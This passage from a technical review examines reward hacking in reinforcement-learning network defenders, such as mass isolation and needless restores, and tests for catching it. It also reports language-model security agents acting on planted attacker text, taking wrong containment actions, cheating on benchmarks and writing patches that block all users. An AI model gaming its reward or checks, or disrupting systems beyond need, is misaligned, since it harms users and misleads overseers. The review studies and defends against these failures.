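| −1 for each node, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 81.3 | 41.1 |

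The two rewards that give points for a clean network produced the best defenders. A reward that only penalizes total defeat did worst, probably because a defender suffers total defeat less often as it improves, and so has less to learn from.

Bates and colleagues also conclude that simple rewards can lead defenders to use drastic actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them. In Yawning Titan, this depended on who moved first. Defenders that moved first could keep the attacker out with decoys, so those trained on the first reward hardly ever restored a node. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on that reward restored nodes more often than those trained with action penalties.

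In a third set of experiments, the turn order alternated within each episode, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. The defenders did much worse. On the 50-node network, the attacker held an average of 27 nodes against defenders trained on the first reward and 18 against those trained on the second. Bates and colleagues recommend testing defenders this way by default, since real attackers don't take turns.

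Neither the reward of 1 per clean step nor the ground-truth score includes availability. If the defenders could have isolated nodes, disconnecting the whole network would have produced a return at or near 100 and a ground-truth score at or near 0. That is lower than 0.9, the best score otherwise possible when the attacker moves first. Changing the turn order would only increase the advantage of disconnecting the network, because an attacker who can't reach any node gains nothing from moving twice. On a chain with one entry point, disconnecting the entry node alone would probably be enough.

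Ground-truth scoring and varied turn orders are sensible ways to find hidden intrusions, but both would rank a disconnected network above a well-defended one.

Even an availability score can reward actions that interrupt service. The one in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* gives the defender credit for preventing or resolving an attack on a critical server. Restoring a compromised server earns this credit, although it interrupts the service. If the simulator offered isolation and counted an attack on an isolated server as prevented, disconnecting the server would also raise the score.

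### Heavy restoring in MiniCAGE

The preference for restoring also appeared in MiniCAGE, the reimplementation of CAGE Challenge 2, where the standard reward deducts 1 point for each restore. The table gives Bates and colleagues' averages per 100-step episode for PPO defenders.

| Reward | All restores | Restores of user hosts | Restores of enterprise hosts | Disruptions of the operational server |
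|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per clean step | 66.3 | 62.9 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| +1 per clean step, −1 per disruption | 75.2 | 62.9 | 5.2 | 2.56 |
| −1 per disruption | 28.6 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.93 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 85.6 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 0.03 |

(In the first two rows, a clean step is one in which the attacker has not spread beyond the user machines.)

The defenders in the first row were more sparing than those trained on the standard reward, as Bates and colleagues say, but they still wiped a machine in two steps out of three. They mostly wiped user machines, which probably matter less to an organisation than servers do, although the simulator has no users for the wipes to disrupt.

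Defenders trained on the standard reward lost an average of about 99 points per episode, about 86 of them from the restore penalty. Constant restoring would lose at least 100, so the trained defenders did barely better. The PPO baseline in the original CAGE Challenge 2 lost only about 30 points to the same attacker. The comparison is rough, because MiniCAGE corrects bugs in the original and Bates and colleagues did not tune their training settings. Still, it suggests that training can fail to find a better policy even when a penalty makes constant restoring a poor one.

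Bates and colleagues also consider whether the standard reward favours sacrificing enterprise hosts. The defender might protect the operational server best by keeping the attacker stuck on machines close to it, where the penalties are small compared with the 10 points for a disruption. They call this strategy untenable for real-world defence. If the standard reward does favour it, the strategy is a form of reward hacking in which the defender gives up part of the network to avoid the largest penalty.

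The standard reward's advantage in protecting the operational server may be larger than the table shows. Defenders trained on a reward of 1 per clean step averaged about −137 points per episode when Bates and colleagues rescored them with the standard reward. Restores and disruptions account for only about 69 of those points. Bates and colleagues attribute the low mean to disruptions of the operational server, but 0.28 disruptions at 10 points each account for less than 3 points. Either the attacker held some servers for long periods or the published number of disruptions is too low.

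### What two leading competition entries did

*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence about individual actions. It examines Cardiffuni and Mindrake, two open-source defenders that finished first and third in CAGE Challenge 2. The researchers ran each defender for 9,000 episodes and recorded the true condition of every host before each of its actions, so they could check whether an action had changed anything.

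Against the attacker that never attacks, both defenders scored exactly zero, the highest possible score. Any actions other than restoring would have earned the same score, but the defenders did nothing at nearly every step. Doing nothing is the right response to a quiet network, so a constant perfect score can also come from a sensible policy.

Both defenders also did their main job well, usually clearing an intruder within one or two steps. Their decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker immediate root access.

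The defenders often used stronger measures than they needed. About 65–70% of restores were on hosts where the attacker had only user-level access. The Remove action would have cleared those hosts just as well, without the 1-point penalty for restoring. When the attacker entered an enterprise host, they typically restored it at once, which Claypoole and colleagues call overkill in many cases.

Some of this may have been a reasonable precaution. Remove fails if the attacker has root access, and a defender with imperfect observations can't always tell. Suppose the infected host is a server and there is a one-in-three chance that the attacker has root. Restoring at once costs 1 point. Trying Remove first costs nothing if it works. If it fails, the defender loses 1 point for another step of root access, 1 point for the restore that follows, and *D* points for any further damage in the meantime.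 The expected cost is

(2 + *D*)/3,

which is less than 1 only when *D* is less than 1. Since a disruption of the operational server costs 10 points, a one-in-ten chance of causing one would be enough to justify restoring immediately. The high share of unnecessary restores therefore doesn't prove that the defenders were playing badly under their reward.

It does show how lightly that reward penalized restoring. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on the users affected rather than being fixed. If restoring a busy server carried a penalty of 5 points, trying Remove first would lose (6 + *D*)/3 points on average and would be better whenever *D* was less than 9.

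Cardiffuni's use of Remove was even more wasteful. Remove works only on hosts with a user-level intruder. It made up about 56% of Cardiffuni's actions, but removals from such hosts made up just 0.26% of all actions, or fewer than one removal in 200. Remove carries no penalty, and Cardiffuni used it whenever it had nothing to respond to, while Mindrake placed decoys.

Needless removals were harmless in the simulator, but on a real machine one might stop a program that someone was using. A defender able to isolate machines without penalty could likewise learn to do so needlessly, and the machines it disconnected would stay offline.

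### Restraint and waste in CAGE Challenge 4

Defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 can cause an outage in more ways, but they also have more reason to avoid one. Claypoole and colleagues explain that several defenders share the network and can block traffic between its security zones, but the team loses points when its actions stop users from working. Restoring a machine takes five steps instead of one.

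Rice and colleagues audited KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two publicly released defenders trained for this challenge. The simulator deducts 1 point for each restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's losses, which implies almost 80 restores in a 500-step episode. With five defenders on the team, restoring takes up about 16% of their combined time. That is far less than in MiniCAGE, but many of the restores still seem misplaced, since only 45.6% met KEEP's own criterion for a correct restore.

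H-MARL Expert scored about 51 points better than KEEP. It wiped machines about half as often, and the smaller restore penalty accounts for 40 of those points. A researcher who knew only the two scores might reasonably assume that H-MARL Expert was much better at stopping attackers.

The audit also found that a policy can request many more restores than the simulator carries out. The simulator ignores any command to a defender that is still busy with an earlier action, but it still deducts points for an ignored restore. Both teams of defenders normally check whether they are busy first. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check for H-MARL Expert, it carried out exactly the same actions but lost another 146 points per episode, all for restores that never ran. Counting the policy's requests would then have given about five times the true number of restores.

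These penalties can outweigh the benefit of correct decisions. Rice and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that overrode some of KEEP's decisions. By KEEP's criterion, 65.2% of the rule's restores were correct, and it recovered more machines than KEEP did. But when the rule sent commands without waiting for busy defenders, it scored 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of the restore penalty.

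*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* reports that its TERLA agents acted only 6–7% of the time in CAGE Challenge 4. A version with a single agent still scored 69% on the paper's measure of effectiveness relative to a defender that does nothing. The result doesn't establish why the agents acted so rarely. The cause could be the penalty for stopping users' work, which CAGE Challenge 2 lacks, or differences in the agents' design and the simulator.

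### Language models with containment tools

Some newer defenders are general-purpose language models with access to security tools. *frontier security agents lack restraint* (jbarnes850, 2026) describes tests of eight such models in OpenSec, a simulator built by the same developer. In each episode, an attacker advances from a phishing email towards data theft. The model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, contain the attack and submit a report. It can contain the attack by isolating a host, blocking a domain or resetting a user's account.

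OpenSec scores what the model does with the following reward:

- **Attribution:** +1 for each detail of the attack that the model identifies correctly, and −0.5 for each one it leaves unknown.
- **Containment:** +1 for each correct action and −0.5 for each wrong one.
- **Manipulation:** −2 each time the model acts on text that the attacker planted in the evidence.
- **Time:** −0.1 per step.

According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, the penalty for wrong containment is capped at 1 point per type of action. A model that has isolated two healthy hosts can therefore isolate more without losing further points, though doing so takes time. Failing to contain the attack carries no penalty.

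These values determine how sure a model has to be before acting. If an action has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is

*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) − 0.1,

which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. Once the model has reached the cap for that type of action, the middle term disappears, and acting is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1. Both thresholds compare acting with ending the episode. If the model would otherwise spend the step on another search, it pays the 0.1 either way, and the thresholds fall to one third and zero. (The search might of course be useful in itself.)

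jbarnes850 ran each model for 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Actions preceded by trusted evidence | Step of first containment | Wrong actions per correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
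| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 10.6 | 0.69 |

jbarnes850 calls the third column a false positive rate and at one point describes it as the share of episodes that the models should have left alone. The other results suggest a different meaning. An attack is under way in every episode, and Sonnet 4.6 made only 0.39 wrong actions for each correct one, so about 28% of its containment actions were wrong. The 92.5% must therefore be the share of episodes with at least one wrong action. That is still a poor result for a security team, because nearly every incident would come with an avoidable outage.

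The same ratios contradict jbarnes850's claim that the models "spray containment actions indiscriminately". Between 56% and 83% of their containment actions were correct. Each model started containing the attack with so few steps left that it could not have averaged more than about 3.5 wrong actions per episode. The cap doesn't reduce a model's penalty until its third wrong action of the same type, so it probably made little difference to these scores.

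Their mistakes were also selective. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated a particular host on the attacker's likely path and blocked harmless domains with names related to billing and human resources. It usually had not looked for evidence about the target first. jbarnes850 thinks it was following general expectations about what attackers want. That is plausible, but the results alone can't confirm it.

None of the eight models had trained on OpenSec's reward, so they didn't learn to over-react from it. Their over-reaction is a problem for anyone who gives them control of a network, but it isn't reward hacking in the sense of exploiting this formula. Training on the formula would do little to correct it, though. An action with a 56% chance of being correct, the lowest average in the table, has an expected reward of about +0.24, so training would tend to reinforce such actions.

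Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite risk. It tied with Kimi K2.5 for the lowest share of episodes with a wrong action, but it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. In all 15, the attacker reached the final stage, the attempt to steal data, and the reward contains no penalty for this.

An attacker might also exploit a defender's readiness to act, for example by tricking it into disconnecting a server that the attacker cannot break into. The planted text in OpenSec includes fake security advisories and forged log entries that look like ordinary evidence. Opus 4.6 acted on text of this kind in 45% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5%, compared with 15–25% for the other models. Cruder instructions to ignore previous orders rarely worked.

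jbarnes850 did train one small model, Qwen3-4B, on OpenSec's reward. The training method resembled GRPO but normalised each part of the reward separately before adding them together. The trained model took containment actions in 75% of episodes, made at least one wrong one in 70%, and acted on planted text in 37.5%. jbarnes850's explanation is that the model learned to act more often, accept the capped penalties and collect the bonuses for correct actions.

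Indiscriminate containment would be reward hacking, and the 0.1 threshold beyond the cap shows why it could raise a model's score. But a model that acts on everything outscores one that does nothing only if some types of action have several correct targets. If each type has only one, the model earns 1 point and loses 1 point per type, and the time penalty leaves it with the lower score.

The experiment also lacks the most important comparison, between Qwen3-4B before and after training. jbarnes850 instead compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-4B may have contained the wrong machines just as often before it received any reward.

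## Zero return variance and other tests for a degenerate defender

If every test episode returns exactly the same score, nothing the attacker did affected the result. Mass isolation would produce that pattern, so constant returns are a good reason to look closely at a defender. They don't prove that the defender is degenerate, because some legitimate defenders also get constant scores. Varying scores don't rule it out either, since some shutdowns produce them.

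### Why isolation makes returns constant

Let *G* be the return of an episode and *Z* the attacker that the defender faced. The law of total variance splits the variance of *G* into two terms:

Var(*G*) = E[Var(*G* | *Z*)] + Var(E[*G* | *Z*]).

The first term is the average variation in return against a single attacker, which comes from luck. The second is the variation in mean return between attackers.

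Suppose the selective defender in the ten-host model meets a weak attacker in half its episodes and a strong one in the rest, and keeps 99% of steps clean against the weak attacker and 95% against the strong one. Its mean return is still 97. The variance is 0.99 within the weak-attacker episodes and 4.75 within the strong-attacker episodes, for an average of 2.87. The difference between the group means, 99 and 95, adds 4, which brings the total variance to 6.87 and the standard deviation to about 2.6.

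Neither term can be negative, so if the total is zero, both terms are zero. Mass isolation makes them zero because every attack on a disconnected host fails, so the reward is 1 at every step regardless of which attacker is present or how lucky it is.

### How surprising is a perfect run?

The selective defender has a perfect episode with probability 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The probability of 20 in a row is about 3.5 × 10^−27, so 20 perfect episodes rule out this particular defender.

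That tiny number is correct only if bad steps are independent. If intrusions are clustered so that only one episode in 20 has any bad steps, the probability of 20 perfect episodes in a row is 0.95^20, or 36%, and it takes 59 perfect episodes for the probability to fall below 5%. A much better defender, with each step independently 99.99% likely to be clean, would have 20 perfect episodes in a row 82% of the time.

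A long perfect run also doesn't rule out failures. After *n* perfect episodes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of imperfect episodes is about 3/*n*. The exact bound is 14% for 20 episodes and about 0.3% for 1,000. If an episode represents a day, 0.3% is about one bad day a year. The bound applies only to the attackers and settings in the test.

More episodes won't separate a shutdown from a flawless defence, since both predict a perfect score every time.

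### Constant scores without a shutdown

The most mundane explanation is a mistake in the test script. If the script resets the random number generator to the same seed before each episode, a deterministic defender plays the same episode 1,000 times. The selective defender would then have a 4.8% chance of scoring 100 every time, and would otherwise repeat some other score, such as 96.

An attacker that never attacks also produces constant returns, which is why two leading CAGE Challenge 2 defenders scored exactly zero against the idle attacker. An attacker that follows a fixed script with no randomness can do the same, at whatever score the defender reaches.

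A ceiling on the score can hide large differences in performance. Bates and colleagues trained some Yawning Titan defenders with a reward of −1 whenever the attacker held every node and 0 otherwise. When the attacker moved first and the defenders could place decoys, their mean return was 0.0 to one decimal place. Returns are whole numbers no higher than zero, so at least 95% of episodes must have had a perfect score. Yet the attacker held about nine nodes on average. These defenders could not isolate anything, and their scores were nearly constant because the reward penalized only total defeat.

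Finally, the defender may simply be that good, like the Yawning Titan defenders that kept the attacker out with decoys.

### Shutdowns with variable scores

A defender that isolates one host per step gives the attacker a chance to capture some hosts first. In the ten-host model, its returns over 100 steps range from 82 to 100, depending on the attacker's luck. All of that variation comes from the first 18 steps, because the reward is 1 in every episode from step 19 onwards. Plotting the variance of the reward at each step would therefore reveal the shutdown, even though the variance of the total return does not.

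User traffic can add variation too. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.01 for each failed request, and users make 100 requests in a quiet episode and 300 in a busy one. Mass isolation makes every request fail, so the return is 99 in a quiet episode and 97 in a busy one. If the two kinds of episode are equally common, the mean is 98, above the selective defender's 97, and the standard deviation is 1. But the mean is the same for every attacker, so the second term of the variance formula is still zero. Replaying the same user traffic against several attackers would reveal this, because the return would not change.

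A harder case is a defender that acts selectively until its first alert and then isolates everything. Suppose every intrusion raises an alert that names the host, and ordinary user activity raises a false alarm in 2% of steps. The defender loses two steps of reward if the first alert is real and none if it is false. Its mean return is about 98.8 with a standard deviation of about 1, so its scores look like those of a slightly better selective defender, even though users can reach the network for only about 20 steps in 100.

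### Scripted policies before training

The easiest test needs no trained defender. The designer writes one script that isolates every host at step 1 and another that does nothing, then compares their returns with what a competent defender could get. In the ten-host model, the first script returns 100, so the designer would know before training that the reward favours a shutdown. The second returns about 3 if each attack succeeds one time in four.

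Designers of tests for language models have sometimes skipped this check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten such tests. One of them, τ-bench, includes requests that a customer-service agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts them as handled correctly if the database is unchanged. A program that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem in 5 of the 115 retail tasks. A network defender can likewise get full marks by doing nothing in an episode where the attacker is idle.

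Two scripts cover only the most obvious policies. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a broader search for faults in the automatic checkers that score language models in training. Before any model trains on a checker, the method feeds the checker many generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing.

A designer could do something similar in the ten-host model by scripting the permanent isolation of every set of hosts. There are 2^10 = 1,024 sets, so running 20 episodes for each would take about 2 million steps, compared with the 1.5 million Bates and colleagues used to train a single defender on ten nodes. The search would also catch a partial hack, such as permanently isolating one exposed web server.

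The number of sets doubles with every added host, so on a 50-host network the designer could try only single hosts and small groups. Scripts will also miss any hack that depends on a sequence of actions nobody thought to script.

### What the defender does, and when

Hicks and colleagues recommend looking at where in the network a trained defender acts and how often it uses each action. Their guidance came from an online workshop in November 2025 with 25 experts from universities, industry and government, and it reflects practical experience more than controlled experiments. Still, it is hard to dispute their main point that the mean return shows only how well a defender has optimised its reward, and that adding the variance is not enough to assess the defender fully.

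The frequency of each action can still mislead. Mass isolation takes one action at step 1 and then does nothing for 99 steps, so isolation makes up 1% of its actions. A selective defender that isolates a host five times in 100 steps uses the action five times as often. A better measure is the number of host-steps spent offline, where one host offline for one step counts as one. If each selective isolation lasts four steps, the selective defender keeps hosts offline for 20 of 1,000 host-steps, while mass isolation keeps them offline for all 1,000.

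The timing of the first isolation is another test. A defender that isolates at step 1, before any alert, cannot be responding to evidence. Doing so might be a sensible precaution in some settings, but a defender that does it in every episode is following a fixed routine.

A designer can make unprompted isolation easier to spot. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes building known hacks into test environments so that a program can detect their use. In a cyber gym, the designer could add a host that the attacker cannot reach and that never raises an alert, then record each time the defender isolates it. This would catch mass isolation immediately, but it would miss a defender that isolates only the hosts exposed to attack.

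### Episodes without an attack

One test is to run the defender against an idle attacker, with simulated users still active, and record which hosts go offline. No shutdown is justified in such an episode. The return can't distinguish the selective defender from mass isolation here, because both score 100 in the ten-host model.

The users' false alarms have to stay on during this test. With the 2% rate above, the defender that shuts everything down at its first alert would do so in about 86% of quiet episodes. Without false alarms, it would never shut anything down and would pass. A defender that never does anything would also pass, so this test has to accompany one with real attacks.

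### New seeds and new attackers

Re-running the evaluation with new random seeds quickly shows whether a script has been replaying one episode. Some change in the scores is normal. When Claypoole and colleagues re-ran the official CAGE Challenge 2 evaluation, their results generally agreed with the published ones, but the exact numbers differed.

Hicks and colleagues also call for several independent training runs with different seeds. Individual runs matter more than their average for detecting a shutdown. If 22 of 25 runs produce a selective defender that scores 97 and three produce a shutdown that scores 100, the average is 97.4, which looks unremarkable, and a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring run would select a shutdown.

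The next step is to change the attacker's strategy, speed and entry point. Hicks and colleagues recommend varied and adaptive attackers because defenders trained against a fixed one tend to fail when conditions shift. A shutdown works equally well against any attacker, so it looks like the most robust defender on this test, and an unchanged score is the warning sign.

Some honest defenders might also score perfectly against every attacker in the set. To distinguish them from degenerate ones, the designer can add an attacker that no connected network could withstand. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses this idea to catch language models that cheat on programming tests. It alters the tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which makes any pass evidence of cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

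In the ten-host model, the equivalent is an attacker that ignores decoys and captures a connected host at the end of every step. Any defender that leaves a host connected gets a return of 0, while mass isolation still gets 100. Bates and colleagues recommend a milder test, which is to alternate who moves first. Their defenders trained with a reward of 1 point per clean step averaged 93.5 when they moved first, but 25.1 when the order alternated. A defender that still scored 100 in every episode with alternating turns would need an explanation.

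A high score against an unbeatable attacker shows that the defender can isolate the network, but isolation may be the right response to such an attacker. It would be a hack if the defender also isolated the network in the quiet episodes.

### Scrambled observations

A selective defender needs information about which hosts the attacker has reached. To test whether a defender uses that information, the designer replaces its observations with those recorded in a different episode, so that the alerts no longer match the network. The selective defender's return should fall sharply, perhaps to the 40 that random play earned in the earlier training example. A defender that uses mass isolation should still earn 100, because it takes the same action whatever it observes.

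*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test for language models, in which the warning sign is a changed result rather than an unchanged one. The researchers described eastbound and westbound trains to each model and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models just listed the eastbound trains, and a checker that looked only at the resulting labels accepted the list. The researchers then renamed the trains and rechecked the same answers. Real rules still worked, but lists of the old names failed. With GPT-5-mini, the number of such shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high.

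An honest defender should do as well after renaming, which keeps the information it needs, but worse after scrambling, which destroys that information. Renaming the hosts would not expose mass isolation, because "isolate everything" means the same thing under any names. It might expose a defender that always isolates host 7, but it could also unfairly penalise an honest defender whose neural network expects each host in a fixed position.

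Scrambling can also produce false positives, since some legitimate policies don't need observations. Yawning Titan defenders that place a decoy at almost every step would probably score just as well with scrambled alerts.

### Availability outside the reward

The most direct test is to have simulated users request services throughout each episode and record how many requests succeed. A defender that uses mass isolation scores zero. The count isn't part of the reward, so training can't exploit it.

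Hicks and colleagues similarly advise measuring what happens in the simulated network independently of the reward, such as how often the attacker attacks hosts, which hosts it attacks, and how. A disconnected network would look good on those measures alone because few attacks succeed there, so the designer also needs a measure of service.

A related item on Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent tests is to also check parts of the environment that the task gave the agent no reason to change. For a network defender, those include every healthy host.

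An availability measure has to count a missing report as a failure. If each host reports its own service problems, a disconnected host reports none and may look healthy. An average can also hide the loss of one important service, and no availability measure can cover a service that the simulator leaves out.

### Automatic detectors

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six automatic detectors and tests them on Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks, but not network defence. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of all hacks, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks.

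Several of the detectors would probably struggle with mass isolation:

- One looks for a falling correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Under mass isolation both are constant, so the correlation is undefined.
- Another flags unusual sequences of actions. After the first step, mass isolation does nothing, which is also what a good defender does in quiet periods.
- A third flags scores more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The selective defender's quartiles are 96 and 98, so the limit is 104, which is above the maximum possible score.

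The most promising test compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its normal value. In the ten-host model, that ratio is close to 1 for the selective defender and about 20 or more for a defender that isolates one host per step. For immediate mass isolation the true reward is zero, so the code would have to handle a division by zero. The test works only if someone has already measured the true objective, including availability.

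### The tests applied to the ten-host model

The scripted shutdown's return of 100 shows that the reward is unsafe, but the designer still has to find out what a particular defender learned. The table applies the remaining tests to four defenders, the last of which is an honest one that keeps out every ordinary attacker with decoys. The figures use the assumptions above and ignore any disruption from restoring hosts.

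| Test | Mass isolation | Shutdown at first alert | Selective | Perfect decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return (standard deviation), fresh seeds | 100 (0) | 98.8 (1.0) | 97 (1.7) | 100 (0) |
| First isolation | Step 1 | Step after first alert | Never | Never |
| Host-steps offline, no attack | 100% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Return against unbeatable attacker | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Return with scrambled observations | 100 | 100 in about 6 of 10 episodes | About 40 | 100 |
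| Average share of hosts users can reach | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Return variance fails to separate the two degenerate defenders, mass isolation and shutdown at first alert, from the two legitimate ones. It groups mass isolation with the perfect decoys, and shutdown at first alert with the selective defender. Scrambling the observations also fails to separate mass isolation from the decoys. The quiet episodes, the unbeatable attacker and the availability measure all separate the degenerate defenders from the legitimate ones.

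A partial hack is harder to classify. A defender that isolates only the worked example's exposed web server at step 1 always scores 100 against ordinary attackers, scores 0 against the unbeatable one, and leaves 90% of hosts reachable. It therefore looks much like the perfect decoys unless the designer sets a strict limit on availability. Recording availability separately for each host would show that the web server was offline in every episode, including the quiet ones.

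## Rewards and limits that make a defender keep services running

Disconnecting every host scores 100 in the ten-host model because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can use the network. A designer can correct this by changing the reward, the training method, or the list of actions the defender may take. Any of these changes can stop mass isolation from scoring best, but most leave room for the same behavior on a smaller scale.

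### Charging for lost service

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, trained defenders on a network of 100 nodes, one of which was a critical server. At each step the defender could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere, or do nothing. The reward was −1 if the attacker held the server or the action was invalid. Otherwise it was

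*r*ₜ = 1 − α(*U*ₜ/*N*)β^*t* − *C*ₜ*r*_c β^*t* − *m*ₜ.

Here *N* is the number of nodes, *U*ₜ is the number that cannot reach the server, *C*ₜ is the number newly compromised, and *r*_c is the penalty for each one newly compromised. The last term, *m*ₜ, is the penalty applied if the server moved. The constants α and β are at least 1.

Against an attacker who could see about a third of the network, the trained defenders' best policy isolated four nodes and kept 92 of the 100 in service. Against one who could see about half, it isolated five and kept 82. So a defender with an isolation action can learn to use it sparingly. But the study was about attackers who tamper with training, and it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty for unreachable nodes from the rest of the set-up.

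Counting unreachable nodes is better than counting isolated ones, because isolating one node can also cut off the nodes behind it. The second policy isolated only one more node than the first, but it made 18 nodes unreachable instead of eight.

In the ten-host model, the simplest version of this penalty (α = β = 1) makes the reward for a clean step equal to the share of hosts still in service. Mass isolation then returns 0, while the selective policy still returns 97. The defender can still use a shutdown as a last resort, because a reward of 0 is better than the −1 for losing a critical server.

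Setting β above 1 makes defenders act quickly, but it also makes the penalty for an outage grow with time, while the penalty for losing the server stays at −1. If α were 1 and β were 1.02, a total outage would score below −1 from step 36 onwards, and the defender would then do better to let the attacker take the server.

CAGE Challenge 4 measures service through simulated users. TTCP, the working group of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that runs the challenge, puts one on every host. These users work locally or contact services, and the defenders lose points when those actions fail. The penalties change as the mission moves from phase 1 to phase 2A, when deployed network A is critical, and then to phase 2B, when network B is. The three numbers in each cell are the points lost when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts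 a service or a user connects to a compromised one.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Contractor network | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 |
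| Internet | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The number of points the defenders lose for an action therefore depends on where and when they take it. A restore lasts five steps. If a user tries to work during two of them, the defenders lose 2 points in most zones but 20 in an operational zone during its mission, in addition to the restore penalty.

Defenders can also block or unblock traffic between two zones in a single step. Blocking itself carries no penalty, but the defender loses points for each request that fails as a result, so a block on a busy link loses points for as long as it lasts and a block on an unused link loses none. In restricted zone A during phase 1, the defender loses 3 points for each failed request and 1 point for each disruption by the attacker, so a block is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three disruptions for every request it stops.

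Blocking everything wouldn't keep the attacker out, because users sometimes open phishing emails that give it a new foothold inside a zone. The defenders also can't reach a perfect score. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) reports that they lose about 60 points per episode to the attacker in the contractor network, which nobody can defend. The paper's own defender, H-MARL Expert, lost about 136 points in the audit by Rice and colleagues, compared with 6,593 for a defender that does nothing. Subtracting the 60 points for the contractor network and the 37 it lost for restoring hosts leaves roughly 40 for everything else.

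The table also has gaps. In phases 2A and 2B, the defender loses no points for anything that happens in the contractor network, although the scenario's drones are controlled from there. In an operational zone during its own mission, a failed request for a service carries no penalty, so a defender could take a server offline and be penalized only for the lost work of the user on that server, however many others depended on it. In restricted zone A during phase 1, the penalty for failing to reach a service is three times the penalty for connecting to a compromised one, which seems hard to justify.

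User agents in CAGE Challenge 4 choose their tasks at random and keep trying during an outage, whereas real users give up. If a designer replaced the random agents with realistic ones, a long outage would produce fewer and fewer failed requests, so the penalty would shrink while the harm continued. The designer can fix this by counting the requests that users would have made on a working network.

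### Requiring security and service together

A designer can also give credit only when the network is both secure and usable. The clearest published example comes from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, asked language models to patch contracts that attackers had robbed. A patch earns

*R* = 1[exploit blocked] · 1[legitimate transactions pass],

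where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To score a patch, the benchmark replays the original attack, which has to fail, and then a set of real transactions by ordinary users, which all have to succeed.

An earlier version had only the first factor, and agents inserted a command at the start of the vulnerable function that cancelled every call to it. This blocked all other users as well as the thief, and is probably the closest software equivalent to disconnecting a network.

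The second factor changes the ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the exploit in 93 of 94 cases, far more than any other model, but only one of its patches also let the legitimate transactions through. GPT-5.5 blocked 45 exploits and preserved normal use in 22 of those cases, or 23.4% of all 94. Huang and colleagues report this as the best result, although they list GPT-5.2 at 24.5% in one table and 17.5% in another. Destructive patches earned no credit under the combined test, but the models were still poor at writing careful ones, even though they could check a patch repeatedly before submitting it.

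In the ten-host model, the equivalent reward is 1 for each step in which the attacker controls no host and all ten hosts answer a test request. Mass isolation scores 0. But isolating a single infected host also loses the whole reward for that step, so the defender learns never to isolate anything. Requiring only eight hosts to answer would allow some isolation, but it would also let the defender keep any two hosts offline permanently without losing reward. If one exposed web server is the source of all the attacks, isolating it and leaving it offline scores 100. Multiplying the security score by the share of hosts that answer avoids both problems.

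The simulator can send a request to one randomly chosen host per step instead of to all ten. A defender that isolates *k* hosts loses the same *k*/10 of its reward on average either way. The choice has to be unpredictable, because if the simulator always contacts host 1, the defender can isolate the other nine and concentrate on protecting that one.

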